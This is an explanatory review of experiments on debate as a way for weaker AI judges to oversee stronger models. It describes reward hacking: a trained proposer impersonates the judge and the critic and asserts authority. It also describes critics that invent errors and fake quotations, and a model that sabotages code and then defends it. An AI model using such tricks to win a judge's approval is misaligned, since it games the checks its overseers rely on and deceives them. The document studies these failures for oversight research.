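In the last section's experiments, people judged debates between humans or between models that had not been trained to debate. In training, models debate many thousands of times, and whatever wins is reinforced. That could be clearer arguments for the truth or tricks that fool the judge. Supporters of debate expect the truth to win most of the time. Researchers have begun to test this by training models to win debates before a judge that is also a language model, usually a weaker one.

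### A weaker model in place of a human judge

People are too slow to judge every debate in a training run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about a Google DeepMind paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, a weaker model is a realistic judge to use in experiments, as well as a convenient one. It also lets experimenters study the oversight of a more capable system on questions whose answers they already know.

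A weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. Judge and debaters often have similar designs and training data, so a person overseeing a superhuman system might be fooled in very different ways than a model judge is. Model judges can also do worse than people. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's verdicts but mostly not those of weaker models. And the experiments with critics described below use mathematics, programs and puzzles, where the truth rarely contradicts anything the judge firmly believes. These experiments can test whether a judge copes with answers that are hard to check, but not whether it would give up a false belief it holds firmly.

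### Early experiments

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weak models to judge debates on many kinds of task. Debate helped the judges when only the debaters could read the text. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the same year, debate did not help on exam questions with no text to quote. The talk also noted that the experiments so far had made judges more accurate, but the goal is to train more accurate models.

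Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. It was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with their initial versions. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

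Refutation contributed little to the improvement. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading a case for each answer by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. The debaters seem to have improved mainly by presenting more evidence, since training nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story.

In these debates each side defended one of two answers, so a judge who rejected the true answer had to accept the false one. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether debate helps a judge reject wrong answers, recognise correct ones, or both. More recent experiments ask the judge to approve or reject a single answer after hearing from a critic, so researchers can count wrong answers approved and correct answers rejected separately.

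### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used this format with debaters that had no special training. A model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the problem and everything the debaters wrote, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

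The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 percent of the time but scores only 41 out of 100.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
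| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it remained significant.

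Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often (s fell) and rejected correct solutions about as often as before (c hardly changed). Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject correct solutions when it saw only the solution, and the largest change with the critic was that it accepted more of them.

This pattern makes sense for programs, since a single input can show that a program is wrong, if the program fails on it, but not that it is right.

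In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. In the other cases it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

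The back-and-forth of debate made no measurable difference, and almost all the benefit came from one independent critique. In the pairs that gained, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time.

### Training a model to win

Better verdicts in a test do not guarantee a better model after training, because a model in training can learn to exploit whatever errors the judge still makes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

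The experimenters trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice and criticised it in the role of Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the experimenters used the true answers only to measure accuracy. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique.

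| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge alone could solve 66.7 percent of these problems, so all three methods produced a model better than its judge. Adding Bob recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The gain was only about two points, but it matters more that accuracy held as training continued, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when the baseline had peaked and would probably train past that point.

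Without a critic, Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training she did this in about 90 percent of solutions. She also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge cut its written reasoning from about 3,000 words to 500 and approved more and more wrong answers. When Bob was present as the critic, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts but did not learn to impersonate him or the judge.

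Debate therefore led the judge to reward fewer wrong answers. It is harder to tell whether the judge also recognised more correct ones, because Kenton and colleagues tracked its reliability with a single correlation that combines both kinds of error. They found no similar benefit from the simpler change of showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one. Alice learned to exploit that judge even faster than the baseline judge.

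Tricks that fool a judge on one problem tend to work on others, but a method for solving one problem may be useless for the next. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model's skill at winning approval carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. Training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on many others.

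### Whether the critic has to learn too

The original proposal trains both debaters, so that each keeps finding the other's weaknesses. The research group Arcadia Alignment found little evidence that training the critic is necessary. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. Without training the model, they then calculated how accurate it would be if it always submitted whichever of several solutions did best with a weaker judge.

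On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the model less accurate. Adding ordinary critiques reversed this. Choosing the critiques the judge found most damaging had no further measurable effect. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while Alice learned worked no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. A model training against a fixed critic has time to find a trick and then use it on every question. Picking the best of a few dozen solutions cannot reveal a trick that takes a long training run to discover. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

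### Refuting an answer and establishing one

In Kenton and colleagues' game, Bob gains only when the judge turns against Alice, so training taught him to attack her answers and did not reward him for helping the judge recognise a correct one. At first he often conceded that her solution was correct, but by late in training he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he learned to ignore it. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

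To find out whether he could learn that as well, the experimenters kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. In one, they rewarded him for saying correctly whether Alice was right, and he learned this well. In the other, they rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. He learned this slowly. The model could tell which answers were correct but had trouble getting the judge to agree.

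This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an unconvincing truth, but the two rewards measure different things, so their learning curves cannot be compared directly. Bob was still improving, which suggests that there were better arguments he had not yet found. Kenton and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its first assessment, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

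They also conclude that when Alice has given a flawed solution, learning to get the judge to adopt the true one is considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Part of the difficulty is that the judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Suppose Alice simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. Bob can easily show that this method is invalid, but the answer is correct. To reach the right verdict, the judge has to do the division itself or follow someone else's. For a hard problem, that means following a whole correct solution, even though pointing out Alice's mistake might take only one line.

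A debate could instead require the judge to reject any solution with a flaw. This would make the judge's task easier and would lower s. It would also lower c for correct answers whose justification has a gap that nobody has yet filled, such as an expert's sound hunch.

### The price of a word limit

The results with a critic depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The experimenters therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but let Bob reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game.

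The collapse makes sense if Bob's tricks work equally well against right and wrong answers. Suppose they cut the judge's approval of correct answers to 3 percent and of wrong ones to 2 percent. Alice then gains only one percentage point of approval by being right, a difference that the randomness of eight votes can easily hide.

A critic that fools the judge does not necessarily ruin training, however. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics in which the critic won with spurious objections, but the proposer still became more accurate. This can happen if spurious objections work somewhat better against wrong answers, leaving c low but still above s. That may satisfy a developer who keeps only the trained Alice, but someone who uses the judge's verdicts to choose answers would discard most of the correct ones.

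The 150-word limit has its own drawback, since some mistakes take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits stop the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a fuller explanation might help the judge. If Bob runs out of space, the judge may approve the wrong answer. The same limit applied to Alice's replies in the runs that allowed them, so the judge could reject her correct answer because she needed more words to defend it. Her original solution had no such limit.

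A longer limit would leave more room for honest explanations, but also for tricks. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking for stronger judges or better rules that would make longer arguments safe. Until someone finds them, this method is least able to defend the truths that need the most explaining.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a benefit in Bob's aggression. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt, and they mostly don't mind if he lies, because they discard his part after training. Alice has to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution to win, so the game discourages wrong answers, but also correct ones for which nobody could make an overwhelming case.

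### Debaters told to argue for the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, making unexplained leaps in her reasoning and occasionally writing admissions such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because a correct solution was usually the easier way to win. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as it had without the instruction, whether or not there was a critic. With a critic, it again fell less after the peak.

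In one version, the experimenters told Bob to mislead a deliberately weakened judge regardless of whether Alice was right. He invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him. Training did not correct this, because lying about a correct solution could still earn him a reward. Alice's accuracy nevertheless improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

Instructing a model to deceive is a mild test, since the model has no lasting goal of its own to protect. The debaters were also evenly matched. In a small preliminary test by Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes, a much larger model sabotaged code and then defended it in a debate against a small opponent. A small judge of the debate caught fewer of the sabotaged programs than a small model that only inspected the code, although the judge also raised fewer false alarms.

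### As the gap grows

Debate is supposed to work even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how its success changes with the gap in ability. For general ability, the paper used Elo ratings from a website where people compare chatbots. In this rating system, which is also used in chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Models of various strengths debated questions with known answers for three rounds, while other models judged.

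More capable judges were right more often on three of the four question sets, including one built around common misconceptions. More capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, because a stronger model also defends the truth better when a copy of it argues the honest side. They took this as a promising sign that a good judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

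From these trends they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time at a gap of 400 points, compared with 50 percent for a judge that tossed a coin. This is the figure most often quoted from the paper's debate results, but it rests on little data. Each set had only 20 questions, and the ratings of the models they list span just 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any they tested. And if the debaters' strength barely matters, a low success rate at a large gap is mainly due to the judge being weak.

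Later results suggest that the overall gap in ability between debaters and judge is a poor guide to whether debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic helped a great deal where the gap was largest, between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5 percent. It did not help gpt-oss-20B, which was only about 9 points behind its debaters. The pairs differed in whether the critic could identify wrong answers better than the judge could, and in whether the judge then checked what the critic said. A wide gap can help the critic find errors the judge would miss, but it can also make the judge less likely to check the critic's objections, since they may be harder to check.

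Kenton and colleagues widened the gap between debaters and judge by weakening the judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Alice learned to exploit this judge sooner, and a single critique gave less protection than before. Bob resorted to bluffs, including made-up quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply to him, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and she was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

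With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference. The extra round mattered when the judge could not work out the answer for itself, which is the situation debate is meant for. The result is also some evidence that a correct answer can survive a false attack if someone can defend it, though Alice used capital letters and accusations against Bob as well as mathematics.
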